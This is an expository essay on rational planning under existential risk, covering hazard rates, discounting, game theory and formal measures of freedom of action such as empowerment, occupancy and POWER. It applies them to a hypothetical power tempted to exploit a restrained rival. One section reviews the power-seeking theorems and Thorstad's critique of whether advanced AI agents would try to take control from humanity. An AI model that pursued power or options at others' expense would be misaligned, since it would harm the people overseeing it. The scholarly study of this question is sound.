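# Long-Run Rational Planning Under Existential Risk and the Exploitation of Restrained Rivals

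## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory, economics and game theory all deal with the problem of long-run planning under existential risk. An agent with lasting aims, such as a state or a firm, must plan over decades or centuries even though civilisation may not last that long, and the agent's own choices affect whether it does. The problem gets harder when a second agent holds back for the sake of safety, because its restraint protects both agents but only the restrained one gives anything up.

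Suppose two powers of roughly equal strength, A and B, are developing a technology that will make its owner richer and stronger. Each year of hurried work on it carries a small chance of a disaster that would destroy civilisation on both sides. B decides to slow down. It caps its programme, spends money on safeguards and accepts lower growth. A can do the same, carry on as before, or speed up and try to gain a permanent lead. Speeding up would restore some of the danger that B's restraint removed. If A's only goal is to keep as many options open as it can for as long as it can, should it take advantage of B's restraint?

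B is a restrained rival: a competitor that gives up growth to lower a danger shared by all. A would be exploiting B if it took a risky advantage that is available only because B restrains itself. In this invented case, A wants future freedom of action, the range of different courses it can still take, measured over a stated horizon (theorists disagree about how to measure it). Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reports an argument about a similar pair of roughly balanced rivals that both acquire advanced nanotechnology. According to the argument, each has a dominant incentive to build up its arms, meaning that it gains by doing so whatever the other does. In a crisis, each also has a dominant incentive to strike first, so the build-up continues until war breaks out. A's situation differs because B, unlike either of those rivals, has already slowed its growth.

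A has to settle three questions that are easily confused. The first is how to treat collapse in its plan. A can treat it as a fact about the world that makes distant payoffs less certain, or as something its own acts make more likely, in which case the added danger counts against each risky act. The second is what B's restraint changes, since it makes a lead easier to win and also lowers the danger A itself faces. The third is which rule of choice to use. A's decision may depend on whether it weighs payoffs by their probabilities or refuses any added risk of ruin, and on whether it takes B's conduct as fixed or expects B to respond.

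"Rational" here means serving the agent's own aim. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) distinguishes two standards for judging how serious a risk is. One is a utility function that represents a single agent's preferences, which suits an adviser to that agent. The other, which Bostrom uses, is an ethically warranted ranking of outcomes. The first standard applies to A's question. If exploiting B serves A's aim, whether A is morally permitted to do so is still an open question.

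### Catastrophe, collapse and domination

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. This follows Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" is important because Bostrom distinguishes terminal risks, which kill their victims or cripple them irreversibly, from endurable ones, which people recover from or find ways to cope with. A world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, is endurable in this sense because humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

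Collapse, the breakdown of civilisation, may or may not be existential. Bostrom counts it as existential if humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. But he also says that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war, and that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. Formal models usually treat collapse as permanent without such an explanation, which simplifies the mathematics but may overstate the danger. From here on, "collapse" means permanent collapse unless otherwise qualified.

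Derek Parfit, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war. He sees a much larger gap between the two wars, because human history may have a billion years to run and the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of it. Parfit is judging value for humanity, but how much worse extinction is for A than a collapse with recovery depends on A's planning horizon and on whether A would still exist as an agent afterwards. If A plans over fifty years and rebuilding takes five hundred, the two outcomes are equally bad for A.

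Domination by a rival is different again. B might one day become so strong that A can never again act without B's permission. Everyone would be alive and the economy might be thriving, but A would have very few options left. This fits Bostrom's category of local terminal risk, which ruins one group permanently while the rest of humanity carries on, as in his example of permanent enslavement. The boundary between domination and existential catastrophe is not sharp, though. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, and counts a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as one. Domination by B would also be one if B's rule wrecked the prospects of humanity at large, but not if B governed tolerably.

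A's choice depends heavily on how it ranks these outcomes. Bostrom argues that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims have reason to keep humanity's options open, and that this requires preventing any existential catastrophe. But A wants to keep its own options open, and it could lose nearly all of them even if humanity keeps its options. The closer A considers domination to be to collapse in badness, the more risk of collapse it will accept to avoid domination. If it considers the two equally bad, it loses nothing by replacing certain domination with a chance of collapse. This reasoning is strongest against a rival that is racing. B has slowed down, which makes it less likely to dominate A for now, so A has less of an excuse to risk collapse.

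### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate is the probability per year that catastrophe strikes, given survival so far. If the rate is constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*

because the world has to survive each year in turn. At an illustrative 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 90%. At 0.2% it is about 82%, and at 1% about 37%. The average wait before catastrophe is 1/*h*, which is a thousand years at 0.1% and only five hundred at 0.2%. The lowest of these rates is not far from published guesses. Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and adds that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. Spread evenly over a hundred years, they come to between 0.11% and 0.22% a year.

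Hazard rates can vary from year to year. The survival probability is then the product of each year's chance of survival, so one reckless year at 5% lowers it about as much as fifty-one careful years at 0.1%. Part of the rate is background hazard, which the agent's own choice does not change. A cannot prevent a supervolcano or directly control what B does, but it can control how hard it pushes its own programme.

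No one can estimate the rate from a long record of past catastrophes, because such catastrophes would have left no observers. The probability is therefore a degree of belief. In Bostrom's example, if you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to enter, even if it is empty. He also warns that most of a small estimated risk may lie in the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts the danger of A's programme at one in a million, that one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the true danger in those cases averages one in a hundred. The overall danger is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A has a motive to believe the reassuring analysis, so it should take this correction seriously.

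### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A planner can use it to compare a safer act that has a mediocre outcome with a riskier act that could have a better one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which small terrorist groups have gained the means to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse order, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Suppose a future without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero. The expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it, so on these figures forming it is the worse choice. It would break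 even if the risk it removed were 5%.

The paper splits such a comparison into two parts. Write *P* for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future if the world does avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the act and *b* for a baseline in which the agent does nothing useful. If catastrophe counts as zero, the gain from the act is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

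The left-hand term is the gain from changing the odds of survival, and the right-hand term is the gain from changing the value of survival. For the world government, these are +1 and −5. The signs are reversed when A is tempted to race ahead. Racing lowers *P* but, if it works, raises *K*, because A would have more options if it survived with an unassailable lead than if it survived level with B.

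The same example shows why the rule of choice matters. Bostrom proposes that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The Forethought paper objects that anyone who applied this rule mechanically would choose the world government. An agent in A's position that borrowed the rule for its own purposes would never speed up if doing so added to the danger, however large the prize, whereas an agent maximising expected value would weigh the size of the prize against the added danger.

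### Three grounds for discounting

Planners who compare benefits at different dates usually discount, giving later benefits less weight. They can have three reasons. The first is pure time preference, which means valuing a thing less only because it comes later. The second is growing wealth, since an extra pound does less good for people who will be richer. The third is the chance of not being there to receive the benefit. The philosopher Toby Ord describes pure time preference as what is left of the discount after a planner has accounted for the other two.

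British government practice shows the three side by side. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the official manual for appraising public projects, builds the rate for the first thirty years as

δ + *L* + μ*g* = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is pure time preference, *L* an allowance for catastrophic risk, *g* the expected growth of consumption per person, and μ a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 3.5%, a benefit of £100 thirty years away counts as about £36 today. For effects on health and life, HM Treasury drops the wealth term, μ*g*, and uses 1.5%, because an extra year of life is not worth less to a richer person. For projects that run beyond fifty years, it asks for a second calculation without pure time preference.

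These figures date from February 2026, and the headline rate has since changed, following an independent review. The Treasury announced on 4 September that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and the University of York (2026) gives the new figure as 3%.

Using the Treasury's 1% as a hazard rate would be a mistake. A 1% yearly chance that civilisation ends would imply about a 37% chance of surviving the century, which is not what the Treasury means. Its allowance covers such things as natural disasters that disrupt a project, with a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the review behind the change, found that the term mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They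 kept the 1% but justified it instead as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

Their review also shows that the risk of disaster can raise or lower the discount rate. If nobody will be left to benefit, A has a reason to discount the future. If a collapse leaves survivors who are much poorer but may recover, whatever A saves for them is worth more, so A has a reason to save. Freeman and Groom take half a percentage point off the risk-free rate to account for the possibility that people will be poorer.

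For an agent with A's aim, the risk of not surviving is the most important reason to discount the future. Pure time preference fits badly with wanting options for as long as possible, and growing wealth matters only if an extra option is worth less to an agent that already has many. But a planner that discounts for survival at a fixed rate cannot account for an act of its own that would change the rate. Freeman and Groom say, in a passage on environmental loss, that real options methods handle irreversible outcomes better than standard discounting does. Those methods put a value on being able to decide later, which is close to what A is trying to preserve.

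### Nash equilibrium

The ideas so far could apply to a single planner, but when there are two, what each should do may depend on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each party, from which neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome is stable, but it can be bad for everyone. If each power gains by speeding up regardless of what the other does, both speed up, and both may end up worse off than if they had both held back. Bostrom gives part of the reason when he calls reductions in existential risk global public goods, which markets may undersupply because whoever provides them gets only a share of the benefit.

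A game can have more than one equilibrium, and mutual restraint may be one of them. It is an equilibrium only if neither A nor B would do better by speeding up while the other holds back. If A would do better, B's restraint is generous but unstable, and B has reason to question how long it can keep holding back.

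## What it means to maximise future freedom of action

A wants to keep as many options open as it can, for as long as it can. That aim is too vague to settle whether a risky lead over B is worth having. A has to decide what counts as an option, how much one more option adds when it already has many, and how many options it would give up to survive longer. Physicists, computer scientists and economists have proposed exact measures, and an agent using one will take risks it would refuse under another.

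### Possible paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from physics. Take a system in its present state *X* and consider every path it might follow up to some horizon τ. Its causal path entropy is

*S*(*X*, τ) = −*k* ∫ Pr(path | *X*) ln Pr(path | *X*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the integral runs over all the paths. Entropy measures spread. It is high when many different paths are about equally likely and low when one path is nearly certain. Wissner-Gross and Freer then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy:

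*F*(*X*, τ) = *T* ∇*S*(*X*, τ)

Here ∇*S* points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force. For a simple mechanical system, the force is an average of the random kicks the system might receive next, weighted by the diversity of the long-run paths that each kick opens up.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four settings. A particle in a box moved to the centre, away from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it there, since an upright pole can easily reach any other angle. In a puzzle that imitates tool-use tests for chimpanzees and crows, a large disk knocked a small disk into a narrow tube, which freed a third disk that the large one could not reach. In a cooperation puzzle, two disks in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at once and brought an object within reach of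 both. Such behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy and the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, which for the pole is the time it needs to swing through a half circle. These are toy systems, and Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag in the string puzzle so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. The simulations show that the rule can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but not that animals or states follow it.

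### Control over outcomes

Path entropy ignores the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, depends on that difference. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later situation, in the sense in which engineers speak of the capacity of a telephone line. For a run of *n* actions, *A*ⁿ, and the state that follows, *S*ₙ, it is

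*E* = max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₙ) = max [*H*(*S*ₙ) − *H*(*S*ₙ | *A*ⁿ)]

where *I* is mutual information, *H* is entropy, and the maximum is over all the ways of mixing the possible action sequences. *H*(*S*ₙ) is the variety of outcomes. Subtracting *H*(*S*ₙ | *A*ⁿ) removes whatever part of that variety the agent's actions do not determine. An agent with perfect control over *N* distinguishable states has log₂ *N* bits of empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes, and an agent whose actions do nothing has zero.

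Klyubin and his colleagues assumed that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses a version in which the agent observes what happens and adjusts its actions. This version suits A better, because a state or firm that plans over fifty years will change course many times, and the ability to do so is a large part of what it wants to keep.

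### Variety over a lifetime

Empowerment measures what an agent could do by a certain date, whether or not it ever does it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose instead that agents try to live through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The agent chooses a policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state, that maximises

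*V* = E Σ γ^*t* [α *H*(action | state) + β *H*(next state | state, action)]

The sum runs over all future steps *t*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. The weight α sets how much the agent values variety in its own actions, and β sets how much it values unpredictability in what follows from them.

Entropy is a logarithmic measure, which lets the agent add up its freedom year by year. Four options a year for ten years make 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million. Taking the base-2 logarithm turns that product into a sum of two bits a year, or 20 bits in total. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that rewards less likely paths more, changes smoothly and adds up across the stages of a path.

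### The ability to reach many goals

None of these measures asks whether the options are any good. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring in value by imagining that the agent might have any of a range of goals. They define

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R* is a reward function, which gives each state a score, and *V*\* is the best discounted total the agent could get from state *s* if *R* were its goal. The expectation is over the possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) denies the agent credit for where it already is, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If the score of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent can reach and hold either of two states has POWER of 2/3, because 2/3 is the average of the better of two draws.

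Economists reached similar ideas by asking how to rank sets of options, or menus. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that three plausible conditions leave only one ranking. The conditions are that all menus with a single item offer equal freedom, that two items offer more freedom than one of them alone, and that adding the same new item to two menus does not change which ranks higher. The ranking that satisfies them simply counts the items. David Kreps, in 1979, had modelled a person who chooses a menu before knowing their own future tastes. The value of a menu *M* is then

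*V*(*M*) = Σₖ max *u*ₖ(*x*)

where *u*ₖ is the utility of an item *x* under possible taste *k*, and the maximum is over the items in *M*. A larger menu is never worse, but a new item adds value only if some future taste would pick it. POWER has the same structure, with goals in place of tastes and courses through the world in place of menu items.

### Death as a state without options

When an agent has only one possible course of action, the logarithm of its number of options is zero. In the occupancy models, a dead agent can only stay in the same state, so its value is zero from then on. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) equates zero empowerment with the agent's death. Causal path entropy has no dead agents, but it has forbidden regions that no path may enter, and the force pushes the system away from them. Under POWER with random scores, the dead state gets 1/2, the average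 of a single draw, because a goal might favour it. If the agent's only possible goal were to be dead, the dead state would have the highest POWER.

Death is therefore a finite loss. An agent that uses one of these measures will accept some risk of dying in return for enough extra options while it lives.

Empowerment also affects how A should compare collapse with domination by B. If B left A alive but unable to affect anything, A's empowerment would be zero, the same as if it were dead. If B reduced A's effective courses of action from four to two, A's empowerment would fall from two bits to one. An agent that measures its freedom this way has no reason to treat all domination as equivalent to collapse, and should ask how much freedom of action B would leave it.

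Death also scores zero partly because of how the modeller sets up the problem. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that occupancy agents behave sensibly because the division of the world into actions and states already contains a survival constraint. The buildings of a ruined civilisation still fall in unpredictable ways, so an observer who counted every physical state would find plenty of entropy there. The aversion to death depends on counting only the choices of a living agent, or on assuming that nothing varies after it dies.

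### Four safe options or eight risky ones

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A safe life offers 4 options a year. A risky life offers 8, but each year ends with a 1% chance of permanent collapse, after which the agent has no options. Both agents are certain to have their first year's options.

Suppose the agent counts options by logarithm. The safe life is then worth 2 bits a year and the risky life 3 bits a year while it lasts. With a yearly discount factor γ, their totals are 2/(1 − γ) and 3/(1 − 0.99γ). The risky life wins when

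3(1 − γ) > 2(1 − 0.99γ), that is, when γ < 1/1.02 ≈ 0.980

A linear agent, which counts options one by one, values the risky life at 8 and the safe one at 4, instead of 3 and 2. It prefers the risky life if its discount factor is below 1/1.01, or about 0.990. That is a discount rate above 1% a year, while the logarithmic agent takes the risk only above 2%. An agent that averages over random goals is even more cautious, because doubling its options gains it little: the best of four random draws averages 0.80 and the best of eight 0.89.

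| How the agent counts | 4 options | 8 options | Dead | Takes the risk if γ is below | Without discounting, takes the risk for horizons up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.990 | 159 years |
| By logarithm | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0.980 | 88 years |
| Best of several random goals | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.967 | 55 years |

The last column shows what a finite horizon leaves out. Over *T* undiscounted years, the logarithmic agent expects 300(1 − 0.99^*T*) bits from the risky life and 2*T* from the safe one. Over 88 years the totals are 176.1 and 176, so it takes the risk, but over 89 years they are 177.4 and 178, so it refuses. The agent gains the extra options from the first year, while the loss from an early death grows with every year it might otherwise have lived, and a short horizon excludes most of that loss.

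Replanning each year does not solve the problem. An agent that always looks fifty years ahead will calculate each year that the risky life offers about 118 bits against 100, and will choose it again. Its chance of lasting two centuries is about 13%. It never makes a mistake by its own standard, because the years it is likely to lose are mostly beyond its horizon.

Empowerment is a stricter measure for a given horizon because it counts only the endpoint. Suppose that A's final situation reveals every choice it made along the way, unless a collapse has erased the record, and that A faces a 1% risk of collapse in each of the *T* years before the endpoint. The risky life then carries 3*T* × 0.99^*T* bits, compared with 2*T* for the safe life, and wins only up to 40 years. Options A had before it died add nothing to this total, but they count in the occupancy measure, which therefore penalises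 a short and varied life less.

The most reckless agent would count whole sequences of choices one by one. Over ten years, the safe life contains about a million sequences and the risky life about a billion, so the expected number would be higher on the risky life even if the yearly hazard were close to 50%. An agent that took "as many options as possible" to mean counting in this way, as the phrase suggests, would hardly care about survival.

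### What simulated agents do to stay alive

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether an agent that seeks only variety would keep itself alive. They put it in a grid of four rooms, each with a little food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy, and the agent died when it ran out. Nobody told it to eat, but it built up reserves, explored all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent that sought food as a reward spent most of its time beside one source, and an agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid.

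In a cat-and-mouse version, the occupancy-seeking mouse often teased the cat and led it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a comparison mouse that earned a point for every step it stayed alive went clockwise in 90% of its circuits. The researchers adjusted the random errors of the comparison agents until average lifetimes matched, so these experiments show that the occupancy agent behaves more variably over a lifetime of the same length, not that it lives longer.

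*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the principle with active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce their uncertainty about the world. (Moreno-Bote is one of the principle's originators.) The agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could not tell from a distance whether a source was full. The active inference agent had a setting, *d*, for how strictly it kept to the action it rated best. At *d* = 0.5 it explored widely and lived for 539 steps on average. At *d* = 10 it lived for 4,883 steps and almost never left one food source.

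The occupancy agent's lifespan was closest to that of the active inference agent at *d* = 0.8. At that setting, the occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent, and spent 26% of its time on a food source, compared with 41%. It therefore moved around more over a similar lifespan, but the active inference agent outlived it at stricter settings. A's wish for as many options as possible, for as long as possible, contains the same conflict, because an agent that maximises the total variety of its life will not usually maximise its length.

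The contrast between the theories also depends partly on the penalty for death, which the experimenters had to choose for the active inference agent. With no penalty, the agent rated being nearly dead above being well fed at every value of *d* up to about 2.5. A penalty of about 1,382 was consistent with the agent's other preferences, but it made the agent extremely cautious. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which kept the agent alive while leaving it some freedom to explore.

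Empowerment was the hardest of the three to test at long range. Its agent looked five steps ahead, but the food sources were eight steps apart, so at one source it could not take the other into account. With five possible actions per step, extending the plan from five steps to ten raises the number of action sequences from 3,125 to nearly ten million. The agent's failure to travel may be due more to the amount of computation empowerment requires than to the goal of maximising it.

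### Noise that looks like freedom

The physicist Hilbert Kappen objected to causal path entropy in a 2013 comment on the paper. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. Suppose time moves in discrete steps, and each step is a fixed rule plus a random kick, with the same spread of kicks everywhere. Every step then adds the same uncertainty wherever the system is. Path entropy is therefore equal in all states, so it has no slope and the force is zero. The objection applies directly to Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, because the spread of the kicks in them does not depend on position.

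One reply is that Wissner-Gross and Freer's systems have walls. Their model assigns zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region, so a particle near a wall has fewer paths open to it than a particle in the middle. They also say that the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere. Walls can explain the particle in the box, but they explain the balancing pole less obviously, since no wall surrounds the upright position. If the reply is right, the force comes from the forbidden region. For A, that region is collapse, and how far A keeps away from it will depend on where the modeller draws the boundary.

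More broadly, treating unpredictability as freedom can obscure the difference between choosing an outcome and getting it by chance. For example, one room might have a dial with eight working settings, and another an eight-sided die that rolls by itself. If the agent turns the dial at random, both rooms have eight equally likely futures and a path entropy of three bits. Empowerment is three bits in the room with the dial but zero in the room with the die. An agent that averages over random goals can expect 0.89 from the dial, since it can pick the best setting, but only 0.50 from the die. For an occupancy agent, the die's value depends on β, the weight on unpredictable outcomes. The die has no value if β is zero, and the same value as the dial if β equals α.

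The same mistake can make danger attractive. In the example of the two lives, a 1% chance of death each year carries about 0.08 bits of entropy. An agent with β equal to α would add this uncertainty about its own death to the value of the risky life, and would take the risk for horizons up to 94 years instead of 88. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found something similar when they made a cart's controls unreliable on one half of its track. The more weight their agent put on unpredictable outcomes, the more time it spent in the unreliable half, which could shorten its life considerably.

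An agent can address this by setting β to zero, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did. Looking further ahead can also help. In the four-room grid, agents with enough foresight spent less time in a room where their movements were random, because they could not reliably get from there to food. But foresight helps only when the randomness threatens something the agent will need later, so an agent like A would do better to count only the variety it controls. A war that destroyed the existing order might leave many outcomes possible without giving A any more control over them.

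### Many worthless options

A person choosing among eight nearly identical brands of soap has more options than a person choosing between two careers. Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks the first person as freer, and so does the logarithm of the number of options. Under Kreps's formula, the extra soaps add almost nothing, because the person would gain little from them whatever their future tastes.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection to Turner and colleagues. They prove that if the futures open from one state contain a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the state with more futures has at least as much POWER on most ways of shuffling the rewards. Moving towards more options also tends to be the best action, under conditions that many environments with a shutdown state meet. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with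 "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we cannot predict what it will do from the number of states.

The definition of POWER can answer part of this objection, because it allows any bounded distribution over goals. If every goal gives all the Dreamland states the same score, then choosing among a thousand of them is no better than having one, and Dreamland's POWER falls to that of a single state. But someone has to decide which states are alike before calculating anything, and the theorem about most shufflings doesn't help with that decision. A has the same problem, because it cannot count its options until it has decided which differences matter.

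### Whether agents generally want power

Turner and colleagues aimed to explain why agents with many different goals might all seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that their theorem does not show that advanced artificial agents would probably try to take control from humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that did pursue some power might also stop well short of disempowering everyone else.

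He also argues that the theorems show only a tendency to preserve options and avoid shutdown, which is a milder result than their readers need. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad cites, finds a similar tendency but argues that disempowering humans might close options off, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. In 2024 Thorstad also complained that the models assume very little about the people who design an agent, and that they give the agent great cunning but almost no moral understanding.

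Thorstad adds in his 2026 paper that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among outcomes tells us little about any actual agent. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has, so it chooses shutdown. Thorstad also gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Listing more crimes the person could commit against her adds more possible value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to hold one of them.

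A defender of the theorems can reply that they describe optimal behaviour in a given environment and were never forecasts. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. A defender who replies this way concedes Thorstad's main point, that a forecast needs evidence about how agents acquire their goals. Thorstad's argument does not apply to A, because A wants options by assumption. But it is a reason not to treat A as typical, since a real state or firm has other commitments that limit what it will do to gain options.

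It also matters whether an agent wants options as a means to something else or for their own sake. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew even when you have no bottle to open. They treat empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for evolutionary fitness, though they describe the second link as a hypothesis. Kreps's menu-chooser wants flexibility because it is uncertain about its future tastes. Agents who want options as a means should give them up once they have learned what they want and are offered enough in return. For Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, variety is itself the aim, and food and survival are only means to it.

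If A wants options as a means to other goals, it should ask what it would do with a lead over B before it risks collapse to get one. It may find that the extra options serve no purpose it is likely to have. If A wants options for their own sake, every additional one counts, and only the risk and the method of counting limit what it should give up to get more.

### When one agent's freedom reduces another's

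All the measures so far describe one agent in a world with no other planners. With two agents, what each can achieve depends on what the other does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the standard formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. *Goal Revelation* calculates a human's empowerment for a given robot policy, so a change in the robot's behaviour can raise or lower the human's score even if the human's own abilities stay the same.

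B could reduce A's freedom by removing some of its options. If half of A's eight projects need a mineral that B has bought up, A's empowerment drops from 3 bits to 2. B could also interfere without removing any of A's actions. Suppose A has two buttons that produce different outcomes, and B's meddling swaps the outcomes one time in ten. A can still press either button, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If B swaps the outcomes half the time, A's empowerment is zero, because both buttons give the same odds.

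Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a gentler conflict, in which an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined its pet. When the agent valued only variety in its own actions, it left the fence open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on one side. When it gave equal weight to unpredictability in the world, including the pet's position, it left the fence open nearly all the time, even though that meant using the lever less. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent valued the pet only as a source of variety. It would have had less reason to free a rival whose movements threatened its food.

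Looking further ahead can make such conflicts worse. In a maze, a short-sighted agent is content at any junction with several exits, and there may be dozens of these. A far-sighted agent prefers the one central junction from which it can reach the whole maze quickly, so two far-sighted agents will both want to be there. Similarly, A and B may have little conflict over what they need now and still compete for whatever would give one of them the most options in fifty years.

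But the rivals' combined freedom can change, because both lose theirs in a collapse. Suppose, again for illustration, that A has eight options a year and the yearly hazard of collapse is 1%. Counted by logarithm, eight options are 3 bits, so with no discounting and no horizon, A can expect 300 bits in total. If B's rise cut A's options to four a year but the hazard fell to 0.5%, A could expect 400 bits. A would have less freedom in any given year but could expect more over its lifetime.

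## Discounting for collapse and pricing it

Those totals weight each year of A's freedom by the chance that A is still there to use it. As a shortcut, many planners add the hazard rate to their discount rate. This gives the right answer for many decisions, but an agent that uses it to choose between a safe course and a dangerous one can make a serious mistake.

### When a hazard works like impatience

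Discounting for collapse means weighting future payoffs by the agent's chance of surviving to receive them, and treating that chance as fixed. The case for it has three premises: payoffs come only while the agent survives, the agent's choices do not affect the yearly risk of collapse, and the agent knows that risk, which is constant.

Suppose the agent receives a payoff of 1 a year, which could stand for A's freedom of action in an ordinary year on whichever measure A has adopted. Its pure time preference is *r* and the yearly hazard is *h*. Impatience shrinks a payoff *t* years away by a factor of e^(−*rt*). The chance of surviving that long is e^(−*ht*), if the hazard acts continuously, so the expected payoff shrinks by that factor too. Adding up over all future time gives

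∫ e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*) d*t* = 1/(*r* + *h*)

An agent with 1% pure time preference and a 1% hazard therefore values its future at 50. An immortal agent with 2% pure time preference assigns its future the same value, and the two will agree about every choice that does not change the hazard. If pure time preference is zero, the value is 1/*h*.

This treatment of survival goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates it with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may get there first and eat everything, so the blackbird should discount the berries by how often crows tend to arrive. The example works because the blackbird doesn't influence the crows. If its singing attracted them, it should count the risk of losing the berries as a reason not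 to sing.

The premise that payoffs stop at collapse is easy to relax. Suppose that collapse leaves the agent with a smaller payoff, *d*, for ever after. The future is then worth

*d*/*r* + (1 − *d*)/(*r* + *h*)

The agent discounts the part of the future it would keep after a disaster for impatience alone, and the part it would lose for both impatience and the hazard. If the share it would keep, *d*, is 0.4 and both rates are 1%, the future is worth 70, compared with 50 if the disaster would take everything. This matters to A if the disaster it fears is domination by a tolerable rival, or a collapse from which it might recover.

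### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The best-known rate of this kind comes from the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern and his colleagues saw no good reason to care less about people because they live later, but they allowed for the chance that those people will never exist, and put the risk of human extinction at 0.1% a year. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that this was the only component of the review's rate of pure time preference. At this rate, a benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its weight, compared with less than a quarter under the Treasury's combined allowance of 1.5% for time preference and catastrophe.

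Even a rate of 0.1% is high. Beard and Kaczmarek cite a calculation that, if this rate were correct today, people would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

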